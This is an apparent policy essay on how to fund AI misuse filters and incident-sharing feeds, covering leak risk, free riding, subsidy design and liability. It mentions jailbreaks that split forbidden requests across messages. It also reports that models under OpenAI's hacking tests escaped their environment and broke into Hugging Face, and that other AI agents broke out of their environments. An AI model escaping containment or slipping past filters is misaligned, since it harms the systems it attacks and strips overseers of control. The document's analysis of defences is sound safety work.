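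Shafran also compared two ways of spending a subsidy. Halving the price for all seven players raised the share who bought protection by about 26 percentage points. Treating two players as having free protection raised the share among the other five by only about six points, and this smaller effect was not statistically significant in the strictest test. There was no sign that the unsubsidized players bought less protection because others had it, but any increase was small.

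A free safeguard can also make other precautions more useful. Staff who used to search conversations at random can concentrate on the ones a filter flags, so each reviewer finds more. A company that finds threats it would otherwise have missed, as Kyodo did with Coop, might also hire reviewers instead of dismissing them. m₁ would then be lower than m₀, and the filter's total benefit would be greater than its own performance suggests.

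Funders could measure, at modest cost, which effect is stronger. They could send the same kinds of harmful test requests to a deployer before it adopts the filter and again a year later, with the filter switched off for those requests only. If the deployer's own checks missed 10% the first time and 25% the second, the filter would have to block at least 60% of harmful requests just to keep the deployer's users and the public as safe as before.

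## Shared incident feeds

Deployers use an incident feed to learn what has gone wrong elsewhere, and each decides how to respond. A misuse filter makes the same decision for all its adopters, so a feed should carry less risk that they all fail in the same way. But an attacker can also learn how to exploit a weakness from a report that helps deployers fix it.

### From detection to repair

Suppose that users have found a way past one deployer's filter by splitting a forbidden request across several messages. If the deployer belongs to a feed, five things should happen:

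1. The deployer's staff notice the trick and work out which requests it lets through.
2. They report it to the feed, usually with examples.
3. The feed's staff check that the trick works and remove private details about users.
4. They send a description, and perhaps the examples, to the other members.
5. Each member tests its own system and repairs it if the trick works there too.

Only the last step, in which members change their own defences, reduces harm. One member might add a rule to its filter, while another retrains its model or limits the length of conversations. These defences have different weaknesses, so the next trick may defeat only some of them. That advantage disappears if every member's filter automatically applies blocking rules from the feed without a check, because the feed has then become a shared filter.

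In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. KQED reported that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own tests. Hugging Face did not know where the attack came from, and OpenAI, which could have explained it, did not yet know that it had happened. If both companies had been watching a shared incident feed, they might have traced the attack to OpenAI's tests sooner.

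The discoveries that followed one company's report are better evidence. Developers soon found similar incidents at other firms that nobody had discovered or disclosed before, according to *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026). The first company's report had given the others a reason to search their own records.

### Who shares with whom in late 2026

The main feed between AI companies belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The voluntary agreement they signed in March 2025 covers weaknesses in models and their safeguards, attempts to steal or manipulate models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, for instance in biology or hacking (Frontier Model Forum, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, 2026). Members may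 use what they receive only for safety and security.

Member firms of the Frontier Model Forum have exchanged collections of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards, according to the Forum's *Progress Update*. The Forum credits the exchange with concrete improvements at those firms, but neither of its accounts gives the number of reports or repairs. It plans to try sharing with other developers of the most advanced models, which would still leave out small deployers that build on somebody else's model.

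The US government has planned a broader feed since July 2025, when the White House's AI Action Plan called for an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center. Companies in several industries already use such centres, known as ISACs, to warn one another about attacks. In February 2026 an official at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) described the AI version as an "ongoing policy dialogue" and knew of no completion date, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). Companies can already share AI incidents and weaknesses with CISA through a voluntary process.

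A presidential task force on AI took up incident reporting in November. Geller (2026) reported in *As the White House touts its AI task force, CISA is conspicuously missing* that public discussion of the task force had left out CISA, and that experts thought this could hamper its work with companies that run critical infrastructure.

Some people in the industry doubt that a new centre is needed. Meserole (2026), in *Testimony of Chris Meserole*, told Congress that building on trusted relationships would be faster than creating new institutions. IT-ISAC's *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* makes a similar case. Both have an interest in the answer, since Meserole directs the Frontier Model Forum and IT-ISAC is an existing centre, but the slow progress since 2025 supports their view.

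Compulsory reporting works differently, because the reports go to a public authority and not to other companies. California's law, known as SB 53, requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) lists what counts:

- Tampering with a model's trained parameters, or stealing them, if this leads to death or injury.
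- Harm from a catastrophic risk, which an analysis for the California Assembly describes as one that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.
- Loss of control of a model that causes death or injury.

The Hugging Face break-in involved about 700 AI agents, but a state official told a hearing in August that it "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local.

In the EU, companies that sign the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI must report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity. They must then send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident (Future of Life Institute, 2025). New York's RAISE Act sets a 72-hour deadline, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*.

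| Arrangement | Reporting | Who receives the reports |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum agreement | Voluntary | The six member companies |
| CISA's process for AI incidents | Voluntary | CISA |
| OpenAI's own incident reports, regular since September 2026 | Voluntary | The public |
| California's SB 53 | Compulsory for frontier developers | The Office of Emergency Services |
| EU Code of Practice | Compulsory for companies that sign | EU authorities |

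Little of what the authorities receive reaches other deployers. California's office writes one anonymised summary a year for the governor and legislature, and must omit anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity. OpenAI notified EU authorities about the Hugging Face incident, but GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* notes that EU rules do not require developers to share lessons routinely across the industry. These duties help governments supervise developers but do not yet give deployers anything they could use to repair their own systems.

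### Members that read but do not report

A company gains from reading others' reports but rarely from writing its own. Suppose a feed has ten members, and each report saves the other nine $10,000 each but costs the reporter $30,000 in lawyers' time and embarrassment. Nobody writes reports, even though each one would save the other members $90,000 in total. If a foundation paid everyone's membership fee, all ten companies would join but still wouldn't write reports. To change that, the foundation would have to pay the reporter more than $30,000 per report.

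*Using Private and Public Assessments in Security Information Sharing Agreements* (2016) analyses this problem as a game. The model includes one benefit for a firm that discloses incidents, which is that customers may trust it more, especially when many other firms disclose too. But if firms decide only once, the only Nash equilibrium is still that nobody discloses anything, in line with earlier work by Gordon and colleagues. In a real feed, firms deal with one another for years and could expel a member that never contributes. To do that fairly, they would have to distinguish a firm with nothing to report from one that is hiding something.

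Events in 2026 suggest that companies do hold back incident reports. OpenAI and others disclosed a series of cases in which AI agents broke out of their environments, but the disclosures often came weeks or months late, and sometimes only after independent researchers had found the cases, according to The Express Tribune's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026). Some of the delay may have been honest, because the companies may not have noticed the cases sooner.

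Legal risk is one reason companies don't share incidents. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects American companies from liability for some kinds of sharing, but it expires on 11 December 2026 unless Congress renews it (EconoTimes, *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting*, 2026). The government has also replaced a council in which infrastructure companies discussed threats. Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants* reports that the new council lacks the old one's liability protection. Meserole asked Congress for clearer guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export-control law.

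The Frontier Model Forum warns that a legal duty to report can make voluntary sharing worse, because companies will tell other members less about a weakness if doing so also obliges them to tell a regulator. The Forum therefore wants narrow definitions of a reportable incident, with voluntary channels for lesser warnings. GovAI wants compulsory reporting to cover near misses too, since the Hugging Face case fell outside California's definition. The Forum's members would have to file the extra reports, which is a reason to discount its view a little. The two positions are closer than they look, because GovAI also recommends trying out safe harbours for companies that report early and candidly.

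The case for subsidising feeds gets its most ambitious support from Bono (2026), in *The Adversarial Discount*. The title refers to the way a defence loses value as attackers adapt to it. Bono models a defender with N attack surfaces, meaning places where an attacker might get in, and asks how much a clue found at one of them helps at the others. In the version where the defender has a fixed capacity for processing clues, the attacker's initial advantage is

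R₀ = αN / {δ₀s[1 + γ(N − 1)]}.

Here α is the effectiveness of the attacker's AI, δ₀ is the effectiveness of the defender's AI, and s is the defender's capacity for processing clues. The parameter γ ranges from 0, when clues help only where the defender finds them, to 1, when each clue helps everywhere. If R₀ is above 1, extra effort achieves more for the attacker than for the defender.

For example, if α/(δ₀s) is 0.5 and N is 10, R₀ is 5 when γ is 0, about 0.9 when γ is 0.5, and 0.5 when γ is 1. When γ is 1, R₀ no longer depends on the number of surfaces. Bono calls γ "signal cross-correlation". It measures how well a defender connects clues, so a higher γ is better, and it is unrelated to the correlated failures that make a shared filter dangerous.

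Bono then extends the idea to many organisations. Some attacks, as in the Hugging Face case, are visible only to someone who can see clues from several victims, which no company can do alone. A company that shares bears the cost but receives only part of the benefit, so companies share too little. They also spend too much on private defences that only send attackers elsewhere. Bono would move resources from private defence to sharing, but acknowledges that this part is an argument, not a result of the model.

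The model also treats γ as given, with no cost, false clues or leaks. Connecting clues helps detect what attackers do after a compromised supplier infects its customers, as in the LiteLLM attacks, but it does not prevent the infection.

### Whether members spend less on their own defences

A feed can lead a deployer to spend more or less on security, depending on what the reports do for it. Suppose a deployer would lose 100 a year without protection and 100/(1 + sx) if it spends x, where s measures how much each unit of spending achieves. The deployer keeps its total cost lowest by spending

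x = (10√s − 1)/s,

which leaves an expected loss of 10/√s. A feed might raise s by showing staff which weaknesses to repair first. These figures are illustrative.

| Effect of each unit of spending (s) | Spending | Remaining expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0 | 100 |
| 0.04 | 25 | 50 |
| 0.16 | 19 | 25 |
| 1 | 9 | 10 |

Spending rises at first because protection that was not worth buying becomes worthwhile. It later falls because a small amount of spending prevents much of the loss. The remaining loss falls throughout. A feed can also replace work that the deployer used to pay for. If s is 0.04 and the reports replace 10 units of spending, the deployer spends 15 instead of 25 but its expected loss stays at 50, so the feed saves money without making anyone safer.

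The deployer's own risk does not rise in any of these cases, but its neighbours' risk might. In the 2016 game, a firm that receives shared information can cut its security budget, which gives other firms less indirect protection. The firm that shared the information could be one of those that lose protection, which gives it another reason not to share.

Cuts to monitoring do more damage than other cuts because they also reduce what the feed contains. Suppose each of ten deployers has a 20% chance of noticing a new kind of attack, independently of the others. If all ten report what they see, each has an 89% chance of learning about it. If seven of them stop looking and rely on the feed, that chance falls to 49% for all ten.

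| | Chance that a given deployer does not know | Chance that nobody knows |
|---|---|---|
| No feed | 80% | 11% |
| Feed, all ten monitor | 11% | 11% |
| Feed, three monitor | 51% | 51% |

Even with seven free riders, a typical deployer is better informed than it was without the feed, but the chance that no deployer notices an attack rises from 11% to 51%. If very large losses happen when every deployer misses an attack, a subsidy that created this feed would make them more likely, even though average losses would fall. The typical deployer would be worse informed than before only if all ten cut their monitoring until each had only about a 2% chance of noticing an attack.

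### False and missing entries

A feed's mistakes reach all its members. If a report wrongly lists a common medical phrase as part of a jailbreak, every member that acts on it may start to refuse patients' questions. An attacker who gets into the feed could plant such a report, or one that falsely marks a weakness as repaired. Members will catch many of these errors if they test each report on their own systems instead of applying it automatically.

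The Frontier Model Forum warns that short deadlines can produce premature and unreliable reports if the rules assume that a company has already found the root cause. A 72-hour deadline gets a warning out early, but the first report should probably cover only what happened, and the explanation can follow later.

Missing entries are harder to notice, because a feed with no new entries may mean that no incidents happened, that nobody looked for them or that nobody wanted to report them. Matias and Zhang argue that incident reporting should extend beyond the most advanced models. They cite a University of Toronto demonstration in which publicly available models, running on local machines, powered a computer worm that adapted its strategy as it spread. A feed restricted to six large developers might contain no reports of such an attack.

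Adding more reports is only a partial solution, because members have limited time to read them. Suppose a feed carries 100 reports a week, five of which matter, and a member can check 20. If the member picks at random, it will find one of the five on average. If the feed's staff cut the list to 25 but discard one important report by mistake, the member will find about three. That member is better off, but the discarded report is now missing from everyone's feed.

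Shared reports can also make members' defences more alike. The Forum's agreement lets companies use what they receive to generate training data and build tests. If six developers train their models against the same collection of jailbreaks, all six will get better at resisting those jailbreaks but may still share weaknesses to others that aren't in the collection.

### When a report leaks before repair

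Each additional recipient might reveal a weakness before others have repaired it. Suppose each has a 1% chance of doing so, independently of the rest. The chance of at least one leak among n recipients is then 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is 9.6% for ten and 63% for a hundred. With the same invented 1%, it would be about 6% for the Frontier Model Forum's six members and 70% for the 120 organisations in the Open Secure AI Alliance, which has proposed its own exchange.

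A leak matters less if attackers would have found the weakness anyway. Let a be the chance that they find it unaided, and g the share of recipients that repair it in time. Without the feed, attackers can strike a given deployer with probability a. With the feed, they know about the weakness with probability 1 − (1 − a) × 0.99ⁿ, but can use it only against the share 1 − g that has not repaired it. The feed lowers members' expected losses when

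(1 − g)[1 − (1 − a) × 0.99ⁿ] < a.

The table gives the smallest share of recipients that must repair in time for the feed to help.

| Chance that attackers find the weakness unaided | 10 recipients | 100 recipients |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 98% |
| 20% | 28% | 72% |
| 80% | 2% | 14% |

Sharing a weakness widely is worthwhile if attackers will probably find it anyway, even if most members are slow to respond. An obscure weakness is better shared only with the few people who can repair it. If it is in a model that many deployers use, that may be only the company that maintains the model.

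Deployers outside the feed can end up worse off even when all its members gain, because a leak exposes their weaknesses to attackers and they receive no warning. Suppose 100 members and 100 outsiders share a weakness that attackers have a 20% chance of finding unaided. If leaks from the feed raise that chance to 71%, and 90% of members repair the weakness in time, the expected number of victims falls from 20 to 7 among members but rises from 20 to 71 among outsiders. The total almost doubles, from 40 to 78. With 40 or more outsiders, the total rises even if every member repairs in time. Evaluators who survey only members would see the feed's benefits but miss the harm to outsiders.

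This result depends heavily on the invented 1%. If each recipient had only a 0.1% chance of leaking, the expected total would fall from 40 to 30. A funder would therefore need to know how well members keep secrets and how secure the feed is, since a break-in there would expose every report at once.

Slow repairs leave more time for leaks. A letter released by the Senate Commerce Committee (2026) in November warned that testing and installing available fixes across connected systems can take weeks or months. If the 1% leak risk applies to each week, ten recipients that need four weeks to make the repair have a 33% chance of a leak rather than 9.6%. Members can sometimes protect themselves before they have a repair. After AI found serious flaws in PHP, software that runs millions of websites, some governments and companies took their sites offline while they installed the fix. A deployer could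 similarly switch off image uploads for a few days if a report showed that images were getting past its filter.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic's Project Glasswing subsidises the discovery of weaknesses. In April 2026 the company restricted a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because of its hacking ability, and let selected organisations use it to find flaws in their software before attackers did. Most of the flaws must then go through the later steps of a feed, in which somebody reports each one to the software's maintainers, who must repair it.

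Finding flaws faster helps only if repairs keep up. In its letter, the Senate Commerce Committee warned that AI can uncover weaknesses and help attackers exploit them faster than many organisations can respond, and that "finding vulnerabilities is not enough". Meserole had already partly addressed this concern in June, when he told Congress that AI agents can increasingly write and test fixes as well as find flaws. He named Glasswing among the efforts to help defenders find and repair weaknesses faster. Anthropic is a member of the Forum he directs.

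The number of flaws found would therefore be weak evidence of whether such a programme worked. A funder would need to know how many of them maintainers had repaired, how long the repairs took and how dangerous those flaws were.

Private reports would lower expected losses even if maintainers repaired only one flaw in 20 in time. Each report goes to a single maintainer, so its chance of leaking is the earlier 1%. If attackers have a 20% chance of finding the flaw unaided, as assumed earlier, reporting lowers expected losses when the chance of repair in time is above 3.8%. As more attackers get models that can find the same flaws, keeping a flaw secret will prevent fewer attacks and the case for reporting will grow stronger.

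The maintainers' time then limits how many flaws are repaired. If a maintainer can repair five flaws a month and the number reported each month rises from five to fifty, forty-five a month go unrepaired. The extra reports still help if the maintainer can tell which five flaws are the most dangerous and repair those first.

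## Who accepts a subsidy and what it should pay for

A firm may refuse to join a security scheme that would leave every member better off, because if the others go ahead, their precautions will lower its risk anyway and it will avoid the cost of joining. Economists call such a benefit non-excludable, because nobody can withhold it from those who haven't paid.

### Why a firm might stay out

Naghizadeh and Liu (2015), in *A Tale of Two Mechanisms*, asked whether taxes and rewards could always solve this problem. They wanted a scheme to meet three conditions:

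- Efficient investment: firms choose the protection that keeps their combined costs lowest.
- Voluntary participation: no firm does better by staying out while the rest carry on.
- A balanced budget: payments from some firms cover the rewards to others, without outside money.

They proved that no scheme can guarantee all three in every network. One of their counterexamples is a network in which a central firm's protection helps everyone else. In an illustration with invented numbers, there are ten firms, and each would lose 1,000 if nobody invested. If the central firm buys x units of protection at 100 each, every firm's expected loss falls to 1,000e⁻ˣ.

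| | Central firm's spending | Expected loss of each firm | Combined cost of all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central firm acts for itself | 230 | 100 | 1,230 |
| All ten join the scheme | 461 | 10 | 561 |

The scheme saves about 670 in total, but it raises the central firm's cost from 330 to 471, so that firm needs a reward of at least 140. The other nine firms each gain 90, which together is more than enough to cover the reward, but none of them will pay more than 1.1 to belong. If one stays out, the rest will still buy almost as much protection, and that firm's expected loss will be 11.1 instead of 10. The nine will therefore contribute only about 10 between them, leaving the scheme 130 short.

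A funder that supplied the missing 130 would make the saving of 670 possible. The firms could also agree to start only if all ten joined. Each would then compare an expected loss of 10 with one of 100 and be willing to pay up to 90. However, a firm might doubt that the others would cancel the scheme if it refused, since the other nine would still gain by continuing without it. Naghizadeh and Liu suggest that firms that deal with one another repeatedly could meet all three conditions by punishing those that leave.

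Even the firm that receives the reward may prefer to stay out. Naghizadeh and Liu (2013), in *Closing the Price of Anarchy Gap in the Interdependent Security Game*, studied a scheme with a balanced budget in which the firm with the lowest costs does all the protecting and the others compensate it. Suppose protection costs that firm 100 a unit and the next cheapest firm 110, and the other numbers stay the same. The cheapest firm's net cost is 56 if it joins. If it stays out, the next firm takes over the work, and the cheapest firm bears only an expected loss of 12. (The 2013 paper's own condition for this result would require a firm to buy a negative amount of protection, but the conclusion holds in this case.)

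The theorem means that no scheme can guarantee all three conditions in every case. A scheme can still meet them if firms depend more on one another's protection than on their own, and a firm that left the scheme would have to start protecting itself. In several of Naghizadeh and Liu's simulations, though, the schemes that would have saved the most also needed the most outside money.

### Agreements between the firms themselves

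Whether firms can share costs without a funder depends partly on what they know about one another's costs and precautions. In *Cooperative Security Against Interdependent Risks*, Gopalakrishnan and Sankaranarayanan (2022) studied networks such as food supply chains, where a firm can either check everything its partners send or help pay to remove the danger at its source. They proved that a stable way to share the costs always exists when firms know only their own costs and precautions, but may not exist when this information is public.

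An invented example shows why. A supplier would have to spend 100 to make its product safe but would lose only 60 if it didn't, so it does nothing. Each of its two customers spends 60 on inspections. The three firms' combined cost is 180, but would fall to 100 if the customers paid the supplier 40 to make the product safe.

If the supplier's precautions are private, a customer outside the agreement cannot tell whether the product is safe and has to keep paying 60 for inspections. It would rather join and pay 20. If the precautions are public, a customer can see that the other has paid, stop its own inspections and contribute nothing, so each waits for the other to pay.

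Misuse filters are closer to the public case, because outsiders can easily test them. An incident feed can limit its reports to members, so it can offer access in return for contributions. *Collective Upkeep* (Madsen and Shmaya, 2024) studies groups that need regular contributions and finds that if only the members with the lowest costs are asked to contribute, some can leave or misstate their costs. Its solution uses up to two tiers of membership, with more access for those who contribute more.

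A feed could similarly give full technical details to companies that file reports and short warnings to the rest. Unlike free membership, this would reward reporting. But companies that receive only the warnings might take longer to repair the same weakness, and attackers could concentrate on them.

Gopalakrishnan and Sankaranarayanan also looked for arrangements that are stable, fair and simple enough for firms to use. They found one that needs payments only between direct partners, but it doesn't always exist. If all firms have the same costs, tightly connected clusters can rule it out. In those cases, it may be easier to arrange for a funder than to organise a contract among dozens of companies.

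### Firms that would have adopted anyway

A subsidy can go largely to companies that would have adopted the safeguard anyway. Suppose a funder gives 20 companies $50,000 each to install a filter, and 15 of them would have bought it without the money. The funder has paid $1 million for five additional adopters, or $200,000 each. The other 15 payments waste money but do not raise risk.

Who accepts a subsidy also affects how much each adoption reduces risk. Imagine 100 deployers, of which 60 have their own filters and a 10% chance of a serious failure each year, and 40 have no filter and a 50% chance. A free filter lowers the chance to 5%, and 40 deployers take it. The funder could report 40 adopters whichever deployers they are, but the expected number of failures per year falls by 18 if they are the 40 without filters, and by two if they all had their own filters already.

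At first, subsidies may well go more often to companies that already have a filter, where they are less useful, than to companies with none. A company with a safety team is more likely to hear about a new tool and to have engineers who can install it. Replacing its old filter also removes an independent protection, which increases the risk of common failure. A funder could ask applicants what protection they already have and give priority to those with none. If it could not fund every applicant, it could choose among similar ones by lottery and later compare those that received the subsidy with those that did not.

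### Cheaper safety and new deployers

A free filter can also increase the number of deployers, because it lowers the cost of starting an AI service. If risk per deployer falls by 30% but the number of deployers rises by 50%, total risk rises by 5% (0.7 × 1.5 = 1.05). With the same 30% fall, total risk rises whenever the number of deployers grows by more than about 43%.

Entry does more damage if all the deployers share one filter and harm grows with the square of the number that fail together. In the earlier ten-deployer example, expected harm is 5.0 with a shared filter that has a 5% chance of failure. Increasing the number of deployers by half, to 15, more than doubles expected harm, to 0.05 × 15² = 11.25.

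The calculation of a 5% rise assumes that each new deployer adds as much risk as an existing one. If a new company only takes customers from its competitors, the total number of requests may not change, and the filter could still lower total risk by about 30%. If it reaches new users, the added risk comes with benefits to those users, which total expected loss does not include.

The price of filtering probably keeps few companies out of the market by itself. At the price AWS announced in 2024, checking 10 million text units a year costs $1,500, far less than an engineer's salary. Free filtering is more likely to attract new deployers if it replaces a whole safety team, or if large customers and regulators accept the filter as proof that a product is safe. Funders can limit entry by offering the subsidy only to companies already in the market, but this also protects those companies from new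 competitors.

### Dividing a limited budget

Governments have paid firms to improve their security before. The UK government offered grants and vouchers for cybersecurity as part of a £1.9 billion programme between 2015 and 2020. Wang and colleagues had the UK in mind when they developed their 2019 model of how a government should divide such subsidies, but they did not measure what the British grants achieved.

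In the simplest version of their model, an attacker can strike one firm, at no cost. A firm buys protection if its chance of being attacked, multiplied by its loss from an attack, exceeds what it has to pay after the subsidy. The firms' chances of being attacked cannot add up to more than 1. All of them will therefore invest only if

(c₁ − x₁)/(p₁L₁) + (c₂ − x₂)/(p₂L₂) + … ≤ 1,

where cᵢ is the price of protection for firm i, xᵢ its subsidy, pᵢ the chance that an attack on it succeeds without protection, and Lᵢ its loss.

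Suppose protection costs 30 for each of ten firms. An attack would cost five of them 100 each on average, and the other five 50 each. Without subsidies, the terms on the left add up to 4.5. If the government starts with the firms that have more to lose, it must spend 250 to bring the total down to 1. If it starts with those with less to lose, it must spend only 200, because each unit of subsidy does more to change the decision of a firm with a weak reason to invest.

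Grants in proportion to losses would do the opposite. In Wang and colleagues' simulations with 12 to 20 firms, their method for dividing the budget did better than equal shares or shares in proportion to losses. It still did better when they changed the chances of attacks spreading by up to 10%. In some simulations with 50 firms, a small increase in the budget led 16 or 25 more firms to invest at once, so a grant programme that looks ineffective might be only slightly too small.

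Wang and colleagues had no data on how attacks spread between real businesses, so they used two published social networks, one of a highland tribe and one of monks in a monastery. Their model also assumes that protection stops every direct attack, and it leaves out the possibility that protection fails at many firms at once. The model helps a government decide which firms to pay, but not which kind of protection to pay for.

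### Paying deployers to keep their own filters

In the ten-deployer example, a free shared filter did the most good when deployers added it to their existing filters. A small additional payment may be enough to persuade them to keep the old filters. Suppose the old filter costs a deployer $100,000 a year, and a failure costs the deployer $2 million. If the two filters fail independently, keeping the old one lowers the chance of failure from 5% to 0.5%, which is worth $90,000 to the deployer. The deployer therefore switches the old filter off, for a net saving of $10,000. A funder could pay each deployer slightly more than $10,000 a year to keep it, or about $100,000 a year for all ten.

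If the filters have similar weaknesses, the funder has to pay more for a smaller reduction in expected harm. Suppose a deployer's own filter fails in half the cases where the shared one fails. Its own filter is then worth only $50,000 to the deployer, so the funder has to pay about $500,000 a year for all ten deployers, and expected harm is 1.38 instead of 0.095.

The funder would also have to check that the old filters were still running. Some deployers would have kept the filters without payment, but every deployer would have a reason to claim it was about to switch them off.

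### Paying for a choice of filters

A funder could also support several independent filters. The table shows this option for the ten deployers, again assuming that each shared filter has a 5% chance of failing and that harm grows with the square of the number of failures. Except where noted, adopters give up their own filters.

| What the subsidy pays for | Expected failures | Expected harm | Chance of five or more failures |
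|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing: ten separate filters | 1.0 | 1.9 | 0.16% |
| One shared filter | 0.5 | 5.0 | 5% |
| Two filters, serving five deployers each | 0.5 | 2.625 | 9.75% |
| Five filters, serving two deployers each | 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.12% |
| One shared filter, with all ten keeping their own | 0.05 | 0.095 | 0.008% |

If filter j serves mⱼ deployers, expected harm is 0.0475 × (m₁² + m₂² + …) + 0.25. Two filters cannot bring it below 1.9. Three filters bring it just below that level, to 1.87, if they serve four, three and three deployers.

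Dividing the deployers between two filters nearly doubles the chance of at least five failures, because either filter could now cause five. It also cuts the chance that all ten fail together from 5% to 0.25%. Whether two filters are safer than one therefore depends on whether five simultaneous failures already count as a very large loss.

Deployers offered five filters may not spread themselves evenly. If six choose the same filter and the other four each choose a different one of the remaining filters, expected harm is 2.15, which is higher than with no shared filter. A funder could pay more for the less popular filters, or limit how many deployers it supports on each.

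Smaller groups of adopters also attract fewer attacks. In the earlier illustration, breaking a filter was profitable only if it had more than six adopters, so two filters with five adopters each would not be worth attacking. This holds only if the attacker has to find a separate way around each filter, because a trick that defeats both would again let the attacker gain from all ten adopters.

Hidden shared components are therefore the main weakness of this approach. Five filters might use the same base model, training data or cloud service. If each still fails 5% of the time, but one percentage point of that comes from a component they all share, expected harm rises from 1.2 to 1.93, slightly above the level without any shared filter. Before paying for a second filter, a funder should ask what it is built from and test whether it misses the same requests as the first.

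Maintaining several filters also costs more. If keeping one in good condition costs $1 million a year, keeping five costs $5 million, and a funder that divides $1 million among five may leave them all badly maintained. If each of the five failed 15% of the time, expected harm would be 4.8, slightly less than with one filter that failed 5% of the time, but there would be three times as many failures on average. The five would do better than no shared filter only if each failed no more than 7.3% of the time.

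### Paying for upkeep and testing

The money could instead go to improving a single shared filter. Its chance of failure would have to fall from 5% to 1.2% to match the expected harm of five filters. This might be easier than running five good filters if testers can find the remaining faults.

*Should Cyber-Insurance Providers Invest in Software Security?* (Laszka and Grossklags, 2015) examines a similar choice for an insurer. Insurers can spread ordinary risks over many customers, but a flaw in widely used software can produce thousands of claims at once. Laszka and Grossklags proposed that an insurer stop discounting premiums for customers that invest in their own security, and spend the extra income on making shared software safer. The insurer could fund vendors directly, reward people who report flaws or hire developers to work on open-source programs.

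The simulation had 1,500 companies that each used three of 15 software products, with popular products attracting more users. Each product had about a 10% chance of a flaw that attackers would exploit before anyone repaired it. Safety capital is the money the insurer must hold, beyond average claims, to keep its chance of ruin at 0.1%.

| | No investment | Investment of 7.5 in each product |
|---|---|---|
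| Average total claims | 7,032 | 5,536 |
| Claims exceeded with a probability of 0.1% | 10,510 | 6,051 |
| Safety capital | 3,478 | 515 |

Average claims fell by 21%, but safety capital fell by 85%, so money spent on shared components did much more to prevent very large losses than to reduce the average. The size of the effect depends on how cheap security is in the model. There, an investment of 7.5 cuts the chance of an exploited flaw from about 10% to less than 0.01%, a reduction few real vendors could achieve.

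Laszka and Grossklags also compared ways of dividing the money. The insurer's profit was 810 if it funded nothing. Its highest profit was 840 if it funded only the most popular product, 962 if it funded all the products equally, and 967 if it funded them in proportion to their number of users. Once the most popular product was safe, further spending on it achieved nothing, while the other 14 could still cause large losses. Similarly, a funder that protected only the best-known misuse filter could leave large risks in the others.

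An insurer's interests also differ from the public's. It wants to prevent losses that strike many customers at once, but ordinary losses give companies a reason to buy insurance. In the simulation, each company kept a 40% to 60% chance of an incident of its own, and the insurer had no reason to reduce it. The model has only one insurer. If there were several, each could wait for a competitor to pay for safer software, the same problem that keeps firms out of security schemes.

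Upkeep can also fail when different organisations maintain different parts of a safeguard. *Subsidy design for better social outcomes* (2024) finds the smallest subsidy that guarantees a working system when two parties each maintain one of two components the system needs. Suppose each component works half the time without upkeep, a failure costs each party 100, and upkeep costs 35 per component. Maintaining a component is worth 25 to its owner if the other party does nothing, and 50 if the other party maintains its own. A subsidy of 9 for one party may change nothing. A subsidy of 11 gets that party to maintain its component, and the other then does so without payment.

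The same paper calculates what it takes to leave nobody worse off when an inspection finds a broken component. A company that expects to pay for the repair, or to lose customers, may prefer not to inspect. Few companies may therefore take part if a funder pays for testing but doesn't help with repairs.

### Liability, standards and compulsory adoption

Governments can also make deployers pay for the harm they cause. In the first chatbot example, companies that were liable for all the harm would have bought the better filter without a subsidy. But a company with only $1 million to lose would not pay the extra $200,000, because the filter would lower its own expected loss by $60,000.

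Liability for each company's own incidents does not prevent common failure, because no deployer pays for the additional harm when all ten fail together. Naghizadeh and Liu (2013) add that it can be hard to establish what caused the damage. This is especially difficult in cases of misuse, since one person may have used several AI systems.

Making the filter's vendor fully liable creates a different problem. Lam (2015), in *Attack-Deterring and Damage-Control Investments in Cybersecurity*, studied a vendor that can prevent attacks before releasing its software or find and disclose flaws afterwards. After a disclosure, expert customers can protect themselves at their own expense. Because their precautions reduce the damages a fully liable vendor owes and cost it nothing, the vendor relies too much on disclosure, spending too little on prevention and too much on later repairs.

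Lam found that a minimum standard combined with partial liability can lead the vendor and its customers to invest efficiently. The result assumes that a regulator can observe the vendor's investments and choose the right standard. It also leaves out attackers who choose their targets, so it is little help in predicting displacement.

Insurance can weaken liability further. Daniel Woods, who teaches cyber security at the University of Edinburgh, warns that vendors may pass the cost of liability to an insurer without changing how they develop software. Insurers could charge careless vendors more, but a study quoted in Schneier's *On Cybersecurity Insurance* found that they rarely include basic security procedures in contracts and that their discounts give customers little reason to invest.

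A minimum standard works directly on the least protected deployers. If it covers every deployer that attackers could use, it also limits displacement. But deployers can meet the same standard in ways that lead to very different expected harm. If a rule requires every filter to fail no more than 5% of the time, ten deployers could comply with ten different filters, for an expected harm of 0.725, or with one shared filter, for an expected harm of 5.0. To distinguish these cases, a standard would have to cover independence as well as quality. As shown earlier, a weak rule for deployers can also lead the model's creator to invest less in safety.

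Compulsory adoption removes the problems of opting out and selection. But if the law made every deployer replace its own filter with the same shared one, they could all fail together. If the law instead required deployers to add the shared filter to their own, the authority would have to inspect them regularly, since each could save money by switching one filter off. Neither law would stop misusers from moving to deployers abroad or running open-weight models on their own computers.

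| Policy | What it can correct | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| Subsidy for adopting one filter | Underinvestment | Common failure, selection, entry and cuts to other precautions |
| Liability | Harm to outsiders, if courts can trace it and the company can pay | Common failure and losses larger than the company's assets |
| Minimum standard | Very weak protection, and displacement among the deployers it covers | Common failure, if most deployers comply by using the same filter |
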